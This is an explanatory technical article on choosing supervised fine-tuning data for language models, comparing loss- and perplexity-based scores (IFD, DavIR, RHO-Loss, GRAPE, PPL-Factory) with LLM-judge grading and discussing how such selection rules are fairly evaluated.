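# Choosing Fine-Tuning Data by Training Loss or by an LLM Judge: Which Works Better, and Why

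## What data selection is and how it is tested

Data selection for fine-tuning means choosing a smaller set of training examples for a language model from a large collection. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of general text, then usually adapt it by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on pairs of an instruction and a desired response. The full collection of candidate pairs is called the pool, and the model that trains on the chosen pairs is called the trainee.

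Researchers have proposed many rules for choosing fine-tuning data. One kind ranks examples by how improbable their responses are under a language model, which takes one forward pass per example. Another kind asks a strong language model to grade each example. Grading usually costs more, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth the expense, partly because they have tested the rules in different ways.

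### Supervised fine-tuning and the reasons to select

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the effect of SFT with the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy. A fine-tuning example pairs the question with the response "The capital of France is Paris." Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to answer. Developers normally mask the instruction, so its tokens provide context but don't count toward the error that training reduces. The objective is otherwise the same as in pretraining. Because of the masking, the model learns to imitate the responses, including any that are wrong or careless.

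Pools of this kind became cheap in 2023. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs written by people and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Later pools are far larger. For *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 5.8 million examples from the sources behind Tülu 2, an openly documented family of fine-tuned models.

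The most obvious reason to train on only part of a pool is cost, which matters more at larger scales. Selection could have saved less than $100 on Alpaca, but training a model ten times the size on millions of examples is expensive. Another reason is to remove bad examples, since nobody reads millions of machine-written responses before using them. A pool can also be lopsided. Most of the 5.8 million examples that Ivison and colleagues collected come from two sources, FLAN and Open Orca, so a model trained on everything sees comparatively little of anything else.

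There is fairly good evidence that training on a subset can work as well as training on all the data. With the best rule that Ivison and colleagues tried, training on 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, gave an average score within 0.1 points of training on the full pool, and training on subsets of more than a million gave a higher score than the full pool. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Half the data gave nearly the same accuracy as all of it with most of their selection rules, and also with random selection. One exception is LLMBar, a benchmark that measures whether a model can tell a response that follows its instruction from one that does not. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found that training the original 2023 LLaMA model on the full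 dataset consistently gave better results on LLMBar than training it on any subset.

### The selection problem

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, give a standard statement of the task. Let $D$ be the pool, $K$ the largest number of examples allowed, and $\theta_S$ the trainee after training on a subset $S$. If $P(T;\theta_S)$ is the performance of that trained model on a target task $T$, the problem is to find

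$$S^{*}=\underset{S\subseteq D,\;|S|\le K}{\arg\max}\;P(T;\theta_S).$$

The developer cannot look at the test questions while choosing data, so they use a smaller validation set from the same task instead. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) use a "query set" of sample questions and answers for this purpose, and look for the training subset that gives the trained model the lowest average loss on that set. Developers who want a general assistant have no single $T$, so they must use a range of benchmarks, and which benchmarks they choose can affect which selection rule performs better.

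Nobody solves the problem exactly, because the number of ways to pick 1,000 examples out of 52,000 has more than 2,000 digits, and checking each one requires training and testing a model. Most methods instead score every example separately and keep the top $K$. Others keep every example that scores above a threshold.

According to Yin and Rush, this shortcut assumes that performance is monotone, meaning that an extra example never hurts, and submodular, meaning that an example adds less the more data the subset already holds. It also assumes that the validation set resembles the test set. Under these conditions, a greedy procedure, which always takes the most useful example next, is a reasonable approximation.

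Both conditions on performance cause trouble in practice. The condition that extra examples never hurt failed in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, where a subset beat the full pool, and removing harmful examples is one of the motives for selecting at all. Submodularity justifies a greedy procedure that recomputes the value of each remaining example after every pick. Scoring everything once and keeping the top $K$ is cruder because it ignores overlap between examples. If a pool holds fifty near-copies of one excellent geometry problem, each copy earns the same high score, all fifty enter the subset, and forty-nine of them teach the trainee almost nothing. Scoring examples individually doesn't measure coverage, which is how closely the chosen subset matches the spread of topics and tasks in the pool. This weakness comes from the top-$K$ step, so it affects grades from an expensive judge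 as much as statistics that take little compute.

### Loss and perplexity

The cheap statistic is usually the loss. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ made up of $N$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the loss under a scoring model with parameters $\theta$ is

$$L(y\mid x;\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta\left(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\right).$$

At each position the scoring model assigns some probability to the token that really comes next. The formula takes the logarithm of each of these probabilities, averages them and flips the sign, so a response full of improbable tokens has a high loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the same quantity:

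$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x;\theta)=\exp\left(L(y\mid x;\theta)\right).$$

If a response has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The loss is ln(256)/4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the scoring model's average uncertainty was the same as if there were four equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it rises whenever the loss does, and sorting by either gives the same order if both cover the same tokens.

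That proviso matters because different sources compute "loss" over different tokens. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a standard reference for programmers, defines perplexity over a whole sequence. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines it over the response only, given the instruction. Sources also differ in whether they divide by length. *PPL-Factory* (2026) ranks examples by an average over tokens but fine-tunes on a sum. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) ranked examples by a sum over the instruction and response together. A sum grows with every added token, so ranking by it tends to favour long examples, whatever their difficulty.

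### Two families of rule

Loss-based rules need a scoring model, which may be the trainee itself or a smaller model, and one forward pass over each example. A forward pass computes next-token probabilities for a text without generating new text or changing the model's parameters. High-loss examples are usually kept on the argument that the trainee has most to learn from what it cannot yet predict. But a response can also have high loss because it is garbled or false, and the loss alone does not distinguish these cases. Xia and colleagues call rules that need no stronger outside model "self-scoring".

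An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare examples against stated criteria, such as accuracy or helpfulness. The best-known early case is AlpaGasus, from 2023, in which a model behind ChatGPT graded the Alpaca pairs and the developers kept those above a threshold. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the grader rated a considerable portion of the pool as poor, and that the model trained on the remainder outperformed the one trained on everything. A judge can in principle mark down a fluent answer that is wrong, an error that a loss may not reveal. But the developer must run a larger model over the whole pool and rely on its assessment of quality. Xia and colleagues considered judges impractical for pools of a million examples and left them out of their experiments. Ivison and colleagues did not test one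 either, so neither study shows how a judge would have performed at that size.

Their comparisons include other selection rules, such as embedding similarity and gradient methods. Embedding similarity picks examples whose vector representations are close to those of a target task. Gradient methods estimate how a training step on one example would change the loss of the model being trained on that target task.

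### How researchers test a selection rule

To test a selection rule, researchers apply it to a pool of examples, fine-tune a model on the chosen subset and measure its performance. They can credit a difference in performance to the rule only if everything else stays the same. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) follows a strict protocol in which one script trains the same 8-billion-parameter base model for every rule. The pool, subset size, shuffling order, random seed and number of passes over the data also stay the same, so only the list of chosen examples changes.

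The test also needs a baseline. Much of the early literature used the full-data baseline, a copy of the trainee fine-tuned on the entire pool. *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tabulated thirteen selection methods, ten of which had been compared with this baseline. The comparison shows whether a developer can do without the rest of the pool, but it is weak evidence for a particular selection rule, because an arbitrary subset may also match or beat the pool. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), random subsets outscored full-data training on the reasoning average for two of three base models, by 18.8 to 17.9 and by 39.4 to 38.8.

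Selection rules are therefore compared with a random baseline, a model trained on a subset of the same size drawn at random. Drawing this subset takes no computation and roughly preserves the pool's mixture of tasks, but the baseline's score depends on how the draw is done. When Ivison and colleagues drew 326,000 examples uniformly from their unbalanced pool, the trained model averaged 44.5 over seven benchmarks. When they drew evenly from each source instead, it averaged 47.5. A rule that scored 46 would beat the first baseline and lose to the second. Diddee and Ippolito added a harsher check, a "strict random" subset drawn only from examples that none of their selection rules had picked. If a model trained on this subset does well, the examples the rules picked were not indispensable.

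A third comparison is with the zero-shot baseline, which is the trainee model before any fine-tuning. Nayak and colleagues complain that papers on selecting data for a target task often omit this baseline, and in some of their own settings even the strongest methods failed to improve on it. Ranking selection rules means little if fine-tuning does not help at all. To avoid this problem, Pandia and colleagues kept only datasets on which fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

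Scores vary by chance because training involves randomness, and the random baseline also depends on which subset is drawn. Nayak and colleagues therefore drew three random subsets, trained three models for every other method, and reported the spread of scores. Ivison and colleagues repeated only the random baseline and gave single-run scores for the rest, presumably because of the expense. Gaps of a point or less in Ivison and colleagues' results are therefore not very reliable, though larger ones probably are.

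The least settled part of testing is what to measure. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a test with checkable answers, such as MMLU, which covers factual knowledge broadly, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A win rate is the share of instructions on which an evaluator prefers one model's response to another's. Taori and colleagues compared responses themselves in a blind test and counted 90 wins for Alpaca and 89 for the OpenAI model that had generated its training data. Today the evaluator is usually a language model, as in the benchmark AlpacaEval. Such evaluators tend to favour long responses, so Diddee and Ippolito used win rates corrected for length.

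The two kinds of measure can disagree badly. In the 326,000-example test by Ivison and colleagues, selecting data by instruction-following difficulty, a loss-based score, produced a model that scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.2 from balanced random choice. The same model scored 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where balanced random choice gave 87.9. Diddee and Ippolito found a similar disagreement using older data pools. With small subsets, win rates on AlpacaEval were at best weakly related to accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey verifiable instructions. With larger subsets, the two moved in almost opposite directions. Win rates are harder to interpret when the selection rule is an LLM judge. If the judge that picked the data and the evaluator that grades the resulting model favor the same style, the win rate may overstate how well the rule works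 for users.

Results also depend on the subset's size. Diddee and Ippolito tested selection rules on Dolly, a pool of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, and found that the rule with the best win rate at 5,000 examples had the worst at 10,000. A developer who picks a rule from a small pilot may therefore pick a poor one for a larger subset.

### A data budget and a compute budget

So far $K$ has counted examples, which makes it a data budget. This suits a developer whose limit is the length of the training run, but it is an imprecise measure. Two subsets of 10,000 examples can differ greatly in the amount of text, so a rule that favours long responses gives the model more text to train on. Yin and Rush set their budgets as shares of the pool's tokens, which removes most of that advantage. Curves that plot performance against subset size also mix two effects. With a single pass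 over the data, a larger subset means more training steps, so the curve combines the effect of more examples with the effect of more updates.

A compute budget limits the total cost of selecting and training. Yin and Rush replace the condition $|S|\le K$ with

$$C_{\text{train}}(S)+\sum_{x\in D}C_{\text{score}}(x)\le C,$$

where $C$ is the computing available. The sum runs over the whole pool $D$, because a rule must score an example before it can reject it. Suppose that scoring an example costs a third as much as training on it, which is about right for a forward pass through the trainee. Scoring 90,000 examples then costs as much as training on 30,000. A developer who scores them all and trains on the best 10,000 has spent enough to train on 40,000 random ones, and the fair comparison under a compute budget is with those 40,000.

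The best selection method can depend on whether the training budget or the total computing budget is fixed. In 2024 Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on subsets chosen by five methods, none of which used an LLM judge: random choice, word overlap with the target task, embedding similarity, perplexity and a gradient method. With only the training budget fixed, the gradient method did best and perplexity came second. With total computing fixed and a 7-billion-parameter model being trained, both fell behind word overlap and embedding similarity, which needed almost no computing. When the trained model had 70 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model still did the scoring, the gradient method and perplexity moved ahead again, because scoring was now a small share of total computing.

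The number of chosen examples has a similar effect. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the best method measured embedding similarity using the internal states of the model being trained. It beat balanced random choice at every subset size, but once they counted the compute spent on selection, it beat random choice only with about 326,000 or more chosen examples. Scoring the 5.8 million candidates took the same compute for a small subset as for a large one, so it was a small share of the total only when the training run was long.

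## How loss-based scores work

A forward pass gives each example in the pool a loss, but the developer must choose which model computes it and whether to keep or drop examples with high loss. Some methods keep them, some drop them, and others use scores that compare one loss with another.

### Three quantities called "training loss"

The simplest quantity is the loss under the pretrained model, before fine-tuning. It needs no preparation, and most of the rules below use it. But a pretrained model hasn't yet learned to answer instructions, so it may give even a good answer a low probability. Part of the loss therefore reflects the unfamiliar format.

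Some researchers therefore measure the loss after a short warm-up. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted the instructions in the pool into 100 clusters, took ten examples from each, and trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these 1,000 examples for a single pass before scoring the whole pool. Warming up on 300 examples led to clearly better selections than using 100 or none, and more than 300 brought no further gain. With LLaMA 2, they skipped the warm-up, and training on the selected examples still beat training on the full data.

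The loss during training is a third quantity, and it changes with every update. Methods that use it recompute the scores as the model learns, so an example that matters early on can lose its value later. Updated scores fit training better than a single ranking made in advance, but they require scoring throughout training.

### Keeping the highest, the middle or the lowest losses

The argument for keeping the $K$ examples with the highest losses is that training on them should change the model more. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw output score is $p-1$. The gradient's magnitude is therefore only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, but 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05. Examples full of predictable tokens hardly change the model, so training on them seems wasteful.

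The same arithmetic applies when the "correct" token is a mistake. If a response gives the boiling point of ethanol as 178°C instead of 78°C, the extra digit may well get a low probability, and training will push the model towards it just as hard as towards a fact it didn't know. A high loss can mean that the material is new to the model, that the problem is hard, that the response is badly written or that it is wrong. A low loss can mean that the model has already mastered the material, or that the response suits the model so well that it can learn from it without disturbing its other abilities. Wen and Mou (2026) similarly object in *ICLHerd* that a useful example can be easy or hard, so a measure of difficulty alone may miss other aspects of quality.

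To try to avoid both problems, the developer can keep the $K$ examples whose losses are closest to the median. This assumes that errors tend to have the highest losses and mastered material the lowest. The method discards difficult but correct examples along with the errors.

Keeping the examples with the lowest loss makes most sense when the developer wants to discard only a small part of the pool. The rule then removes the highest-loss examples, where errors are probably most common, and the rest still resembles the original pool. If the developer keeps only a few examples, the same rule would select mostly ones that the model can already produce.

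### Instruction-following difficulty

A plain loss has another defect, which is that some responses are improbable whatever the instruction. A list of rare surnames has a high loss even if the instruction asks for exactly that list. In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues found that models trained on the highest-loss Alpaca examples did much worse than the official model trained on all of them. Their remedy was instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares the loss of a response given its instruction, $L(y\mid x)$, with the loss of the same response on its own, $L(y)$. They defined it as a ratio of losses:

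$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{loss}}(x,y)=\frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y)}.$$

Later work mostly uses a ratio of perplexities instead:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}=\exp\bigl(L(y\mid x)-L(y)\bigr).$$

Suppose a response has four tokens. The scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 with the instruction, and 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125 without it. The average losses are 1.04 and 1.73, so IFD is 0.60 as a ratio of losses. The perplexities are 2.83 and 5.66, so IFD is 0.50 as a ratio of perplexities, because the instruction doubled the probability of every token.

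The two definitions can also rank examples differently. For example, a second response might have a loss of 0.2 given the instruction and 0.4 without it. Its ratio of losses would be 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the first response, but its ratio of perplexities would be 0.82, compared with 0.50. The first response therefore has the higher IFD only when IFD is computed from losses. *From Quantity to Quality* uses losses, while *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* use perplexities, so a result obtained with one definition may not hold for the other.

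Both versions equal 1 when the instruction makes no difference to the response's probability. Above 1, the instruction makes the response less probable, which suggests that the two don't match. The usual rule therefore discards every example with an IFD of 1 or more and keeps the highest scores below it, on the assumption that the model has the most trouble following these instructions.

In the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD, Li and colleagues found that the most common tasks were writing stories, generating lists and explaining concepts. In the bottom 5%, they were rewriting, editing and classifying sentences. Li and colleagues concluded that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding, but it may also partly measure how much of the response the instruction already contains. An edited sentence repeats most of the words in the instruction, so seeing the instruction makes it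 far more probable. Thousands of different stories could answer the same request, so the instruction gives little information about the next word of any one of them. Selecting for low overlap would help explain why the model that Ivison and colleagues trained on high-IFD data did well on AlpacaEval and very badly on SQuAD, where the answers are short passages copied from a text in the prompt.

The model that computes the scores doesn't have to be the one being trained. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues computed IFD with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and compared its ranking with LLaMA2-7B's on three pools. The rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was weaker at the top of the ranking, the part that matters for selection. The top 5% by each model's scores had only 24% to 42% of their examples in common. Models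 trained on the GPT-2 subsets still won more comparisons than they lost against models trained on the full pool, as judged by GPT-4. If both subsets work despite sharing so few examples, the exact choice of high-IFD examples can't matter much.

### How a few tokens can drive the score

IFD is an average over tokens, and in many responses most of the tokens have little to do with the instruction. Fu and colleagues looked at the change in each token's log-probability when the instruction is added,

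$$\Delta_t=\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the response. The perplexity version of IFD is then the exponential of minus the average $\Delta_t$. In the four-token example above, each $\Delta_t$ is 0.69, the logarithm of 2.

Fu and colleagues' main illustration is a pair of examples from Alpaca-GPT-4, a version of the Alpaca pool with responses written by GPT-4. One instruction is "Identify a famous scientist." Once the response reaches "Albert", the model can predict "Einstein" with or without the instruction. The two examples had nearly the same IFD, and in both of them $\Delta_t$ was close to zero for most tokens, so a minority of tokens determined how far each score fell below 1. When the researchers left out the least informative tokens, the Einstein example's score dropped to a low value, while the other example's score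 stayed high.

For example, suppose an instruction raises the log-probability of five tokens in a 100-token response by 1 and leaves the other 95, which are filler, unchanged. The average change is 0.05 and IFD is 0.95. A second response, in which every token changes by 0.05, also has an IFD of 0.95. Averaging over the filler hides the instruction's strong effect on five tokens, so the first response gets the same score as the second, where the instruction has little effect on any token.

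Such filler is common. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, about 22% of the response tokens in Alpaca-GPT-4 had a $\Delta_t$ within 0.01 of zero. The share was about 28% with the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A response made entirely of such tokens could have an IFD of about 0.99, near the top of the range that the usual rule keeps.

Fu and colleagues proposed selective IFD, which averages only over a set $I$ of informative tokens:

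$$\text{S-IFD}_k(x,y)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I}\Delta_t\Bigr).$$

A token belongs to $I$ if the size of its $\Delta_t$ is in the top $k$% across the whole pool. For the pair above, $k=75$.

They also found that small changes in wording can shift the scores sharply. When "average" was replaced with "mean" in an instruction asking for the average of four integers, both IFD and S-IFD dropped sharply. Their method, T-SHIRT, looks for examples with more stable scores by adding small random changes to the vectors that represent the tokens and scoring each example several times. It first selects more examples than the budget allows, taking those with the highest average scores, and then keeps the ones whose scores varied least. Models trained on 5% of the pool chosen this way beat models trained on the full pool by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight benchmarks. T-SHIRT makes IFD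 less noisy, but it still favours examples where the instruction helps little, so it remains unclear what a high value means.

### The drop in loss from before to after training

Instead of asking how hard an example is, a developer can ask how much the model learns from it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DavIR*, a later version of a method called LoBaSS, fine-tune the trainee on the entire pool, compare the loss of each example before and after, and then train a fresh copy of the original model on the examples with the largest relative drop:

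$$S_{\text{DavIR}}(x,y)=\frac{L_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)-L_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{L_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If fine-tuning raised the four probabilities in the earlier example from 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss would fall from 1.04 to 0.46. The plain drop would be 0.58, and the DavIR score would be 0.56.

Dividing the drop in loss by the initial loss is meant to correct for response length. Averaging over tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of length, because the later tokens of a long response have more context before them and are easier to predict. Long responses therefore tend to have lower average losses, and the plain drop also correlates with length. On Alpaca, the absolute rank correlation between the plain drop and length was 0.75 for one small Gemma model and 0.83 for another. Dividing by the initial loss reduced these figures to 0.30 and 0.47,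 but on a set of programming problems it raised the correlation for the first model from 0.39 to 0.62.

The change also improved performance. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 6,000 Alpaca examples chosen by DavIR had a win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval, against 15.8% with the plain drop, 16.1% with random choice and 18.3% with the full pool. LLaMA models also did better when trained on 3,000 examples chosen by DavIR than on 9,229 chosen by ChatGPT.

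DavIR scores depend heavily on the model used for scoring. Only 516 examples were in the top 800 for both the 7-billion and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the two models disagreed most on mathematical prompts. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on examples selected with the 13-billion-parameter model's scores, it did worse than a model trained on the whole pool. These results are a reason not to assume that any small model can do the scoring in place of the model being trained, as GPT-2 did in *Superfiltering*.

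DavIR brought no clear gain on GSM8K. Accuracy rose almost in proportion to the number of training problems, regardless of which ones the method dropped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the original LLaMA was so weak at mathematics that it needed all of the problems, or that loss is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to reason.

DavIR handles one ambiguity of high loss fairly well, because a garbled response that stays improbable after training gets a low score. But the trained model is scoring examples it was trained on, so the drop in loss includes memorisation. A wrong answer that is easy to memorise can therefore score as highly as a right one.

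### Held-out examples as a reference

A separate set of trusted examples avoids this problem. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, introduced the reducible holdout loss, or RHO-Loss, a score for finding the example that would most reduce the model's loss on a held-out set $H$ if the model trained on it next.

Answering this directly would take a training step for every candidate, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let $e$ be a candidate and $D_t$ the data that the model has already learned from. Then

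$$p(H\mid D_t,e)=\frac{p(e\mid D_t,H)\;p(H\mid D_t)}{p(e\mid D_t)}.$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into losses. The loss on $H$ after learning $e$ equals the loss on $e$ after learning $H$, plus the present loss on $H$, minus the present loss on $e$. The present loss on $H$ is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison. The best candidate is therefore the one with the largest value of

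$$\ell(e\mid D_t)-\ell(e\mid D_t,H).$$

In words, if studying the held-out set would make an example much easier to predict, then studying the example should help with the held-out set. Computing the second term exactly would still mean retraining at every step, so RHO-Loss trains one reference model on $H$ alone and uses it throughout:

$$S_{\text{RHO}}(x,y)=L(y\mid x;\theta_t)-L(y\mid x;\theta_H).$$

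Here $\theta_t$ is the trainee at the current step and $\theta_H$ is the reference model. An example that the trainee has already learned has a low first term, so it scores low. A mislabelled example also scores low. Its first term is high, but so is its second, because training on trusted data doesn't make the wrong label more predictable. The score can therefore separate errors from new material, which a single loss cannot do. This requires a held-out set $H$ that is clean and covers what the developer cares about. A correct example on a subject missing from $H$ will score low, as if it were mislabelled.

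Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, removed the reference model. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, and there is some evidence that this has effects similar to training. So they put the held-out examples into the prompt in place of training on them:

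$$S_{\text{ICA}}(x,y)=L(y\mid x;\theta_t)-L(y\mid x,H;\theta_t).$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the in-context approximation. The same model supplies both terms, so the score stays up to date as the model changes. Their method weights examples instead of discarding them outright. In each training batch, the highest-scoring example gets a weight of 1, the lowest gets 0 and the others fall in between, and these weights scale each example's influence on the update. They report consistent improvements across several models and datasets. The approximation relies on an empirically observed similarity between prompting and training, which may not hold equally well for every task.

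*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* puts the candidate example in the prompt and measures how far the IFD of related examples falls. With 10% of the data, this method scored slightly higher than selection by IFD in three of four comparisons and slightly lower in the fourth.

The same study tested whether difficult examples make good training data. It ranked the examples in each of two pools twice, once by IFD and once by their average effect on related examples. The rank correlations were positive but weak, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10.1% of their members on Alpaca-GPT-4 and 14.4% on the second pool, while two random tenths would share 10% on average. The hardest examples were therefore only slightly more likely than random ones to be among the most helpful.

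### Choosing among responses instead of instructions

So far each instruction has had one response, and rejecting the response meant losing the instruction. Many public datasets reuse the same instructions with responses from different models, which makes another kind of selection possible. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, introduced a method called GRAPE that keeps every instruction and picks the response that the trainee finds most probable before fine-tuning:

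$$y^{*}(x)=\underset{y\in R(x)}{\arg\max}\;p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of available responses and $\theta_0$ the pretrained model. For responses of equal length, this means keeping the lowest loss, the reverse of the rule that keeps high losses. For responses of different lengths, the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so without a correction the formula leans towards short ones.

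The two rules don't contradict each other, because one compares examples with different instructions and the other compares responses to the same instruction. Across different instructions, much of the variation in loss comes from the subject and difficulty of the task, so keeping the low-loss examples removes unfamiliar subjects and hard problems. Among responses to the same instruction, loss varies mostly with wording, format and line of reasoning, along with any errors. Choosing the lowest-loss response gives the trainee a solution close to its own way of writing and leaves the range of instructions unchanged. A developer could therefore follow both rules by choosing difficult instructions and the most familiar good response to each.

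Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model broad abilities, which a comparatively small fine-tuning set can damage if it differs greatly from the model's usual output. They tested this first on UltraInteract, a set of about 80,800 instructions in coding, mathematics and logic with more than 280,000 responses. They added responses from six larger models and removed those with invalid answers. Because this filter removed most of the wrong responses before they used the loss, the experiment tests how well a response suits the model being trained, not whether a low loss identifies correct answers.

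The table compares GRAPE with the original responses, responses taken only from Llama-3.1-405B (the strongest model in the group), and a random selection three times as large. It gives the average of nine scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Trainee | Original responses | Llama-3.1-405B only | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
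| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE came first for all four trainees. The most surprising result is that data from Llama-3.1-405B was better than the original data for only one trainee. The strongest available model evidently doesn't always produce the best training data for a small model.

A second experiment used data from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two openly documented model families. It covered 350,400 instructions with at least two different responses each, or about 1.03 million instruction-response pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not filter these responses themselves, but some came from preference data and had already been preferred over another response. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the responses GRAPE selected, 32.8 with a random response to each instruction, and 34.2 with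 all the pairs. The least probable responses seem to have given 30.8 (the row is labeled "Highest" but matches the description of the lowest-probability baseline). GRAPE also came first for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, beating random responses by 3.8 and 2.5 points. Training on all the pairs beat random responses for Mistral-7B but not for Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 44.8 against 46.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of GRAPE's gain over random responses came from mathematics, coding and AlpacaEval, while scores on MMLU and a general reasoning benchmark rose by less than 1.5 points.

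GRAPE also beat S2L, which fine-tunes a small model, records how the loss of each example changes during training, groups examples with similar curves and draws equally from each group. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.7 when trained on S2L's selection, slightly less than when trained on randomly chosen responses. The two methods aren't fully comparable, because S2L could choose several responses to one instruction and none to another, while GRAPE always kept the full range of instructions.

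Choosing familiar responses helps only up to a point, since training a model on its own responses can make it worse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on solutions written by an already fine-tuned copy of the same model. Compared with training on the original UltraInteract data, average scores fell from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral-7B and from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the drop to reduced variety in the solutions. GRAPE probably works because other, often stronger, models write the candidates and the trainee's loss is used only to choose between them. A very low loss on text the model wrote itself is a sign that it has little to learn from that text.

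### Changing the rule with the task and the budget

If examples with high, middle or low loss can each be the right choice, a developer may do better to vary the selection rule. *PPL-Factory*, published in July 2026, does this by adjusting both the score and the part of the ranking it keeps.

The score depends on the task. For ordinary text, the method cuts the data into blocks of 2,048 tokens and computes the average loss of each block. For mathematics, it computes one loss for the reasoning steps and another for the final answer. It puts both on a common scale, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and combines them:

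$$S=\tilde{L}_{\text{reasoning}}+0.5\,\tilde{L}_{\text{answer}}.$$

In a plain average over the whole response, a final answer of two or three tokens would count for very little next to a hundred tokens of working.

Which part of the loss ranking to keep depends on how much of the pool the developer wants to use. To keep roughly 60% to 90%, the method takes the examples with the lowest loss, which removes the most extreme ones. For smaller shares, it takes examples from the middle of the ranking. Below about 30%, it samples at random from a wide middle band, because taking only the examples nearest the median could select many similar ones.

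The paper supports this with a small piece of theory. Let $P(s)$ be the distribution of scores in the pool, $Q(s)$ the distribution in the chosen subset and $u(s)$ the usefulness of an example with score $s$. The method should make average usefulness high while keeping $Q$ close to $P$, with a number $\lambda$ setting the importance of closeness. The best choice is

$$Q^{*}(s)\propto P(s)\,\exp\bigl(u(s)/\lambda\bigr).$$

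When $\lambda$ is very large, the exponential is nearly constant, so selection is essentially random. When $\lambda$ is small, the subset concentrates on examples with the most useful scores. $\lambda$ therefore sets where selection falls between random choice and strict ranking, but the formula doesn't determine which scores are useful. The paper lets $u$ change with the budget and bases its shape on argument and on experiments with Wikipedia text, so the rule is consistent with the theory but not proved by it.

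Accuracy on GSM8K varied with the part of the ranking a developer kept. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 10% of the data, *PPL-Factory* reached 67.3% accuracy. Keeping the examples closest to the median gave 65.1%, random choice gave 64.7%, and keeping those with the highest losses gave 58.8%. Training on all the data gave 71.4%. In a separate set of runs with 1% of the data, the method reached 62.9% and random choice 58.1%, compared with 57.5% for the model without fine-tuning.

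The advantage over random choice nearly disappeared for smaller models. At 10% of the data, it was 0.4 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, or at most five questions on a test of 1,319. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gain over random choice was 3.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. That test had only 500 problems, so even the larger gain could be due to chance.

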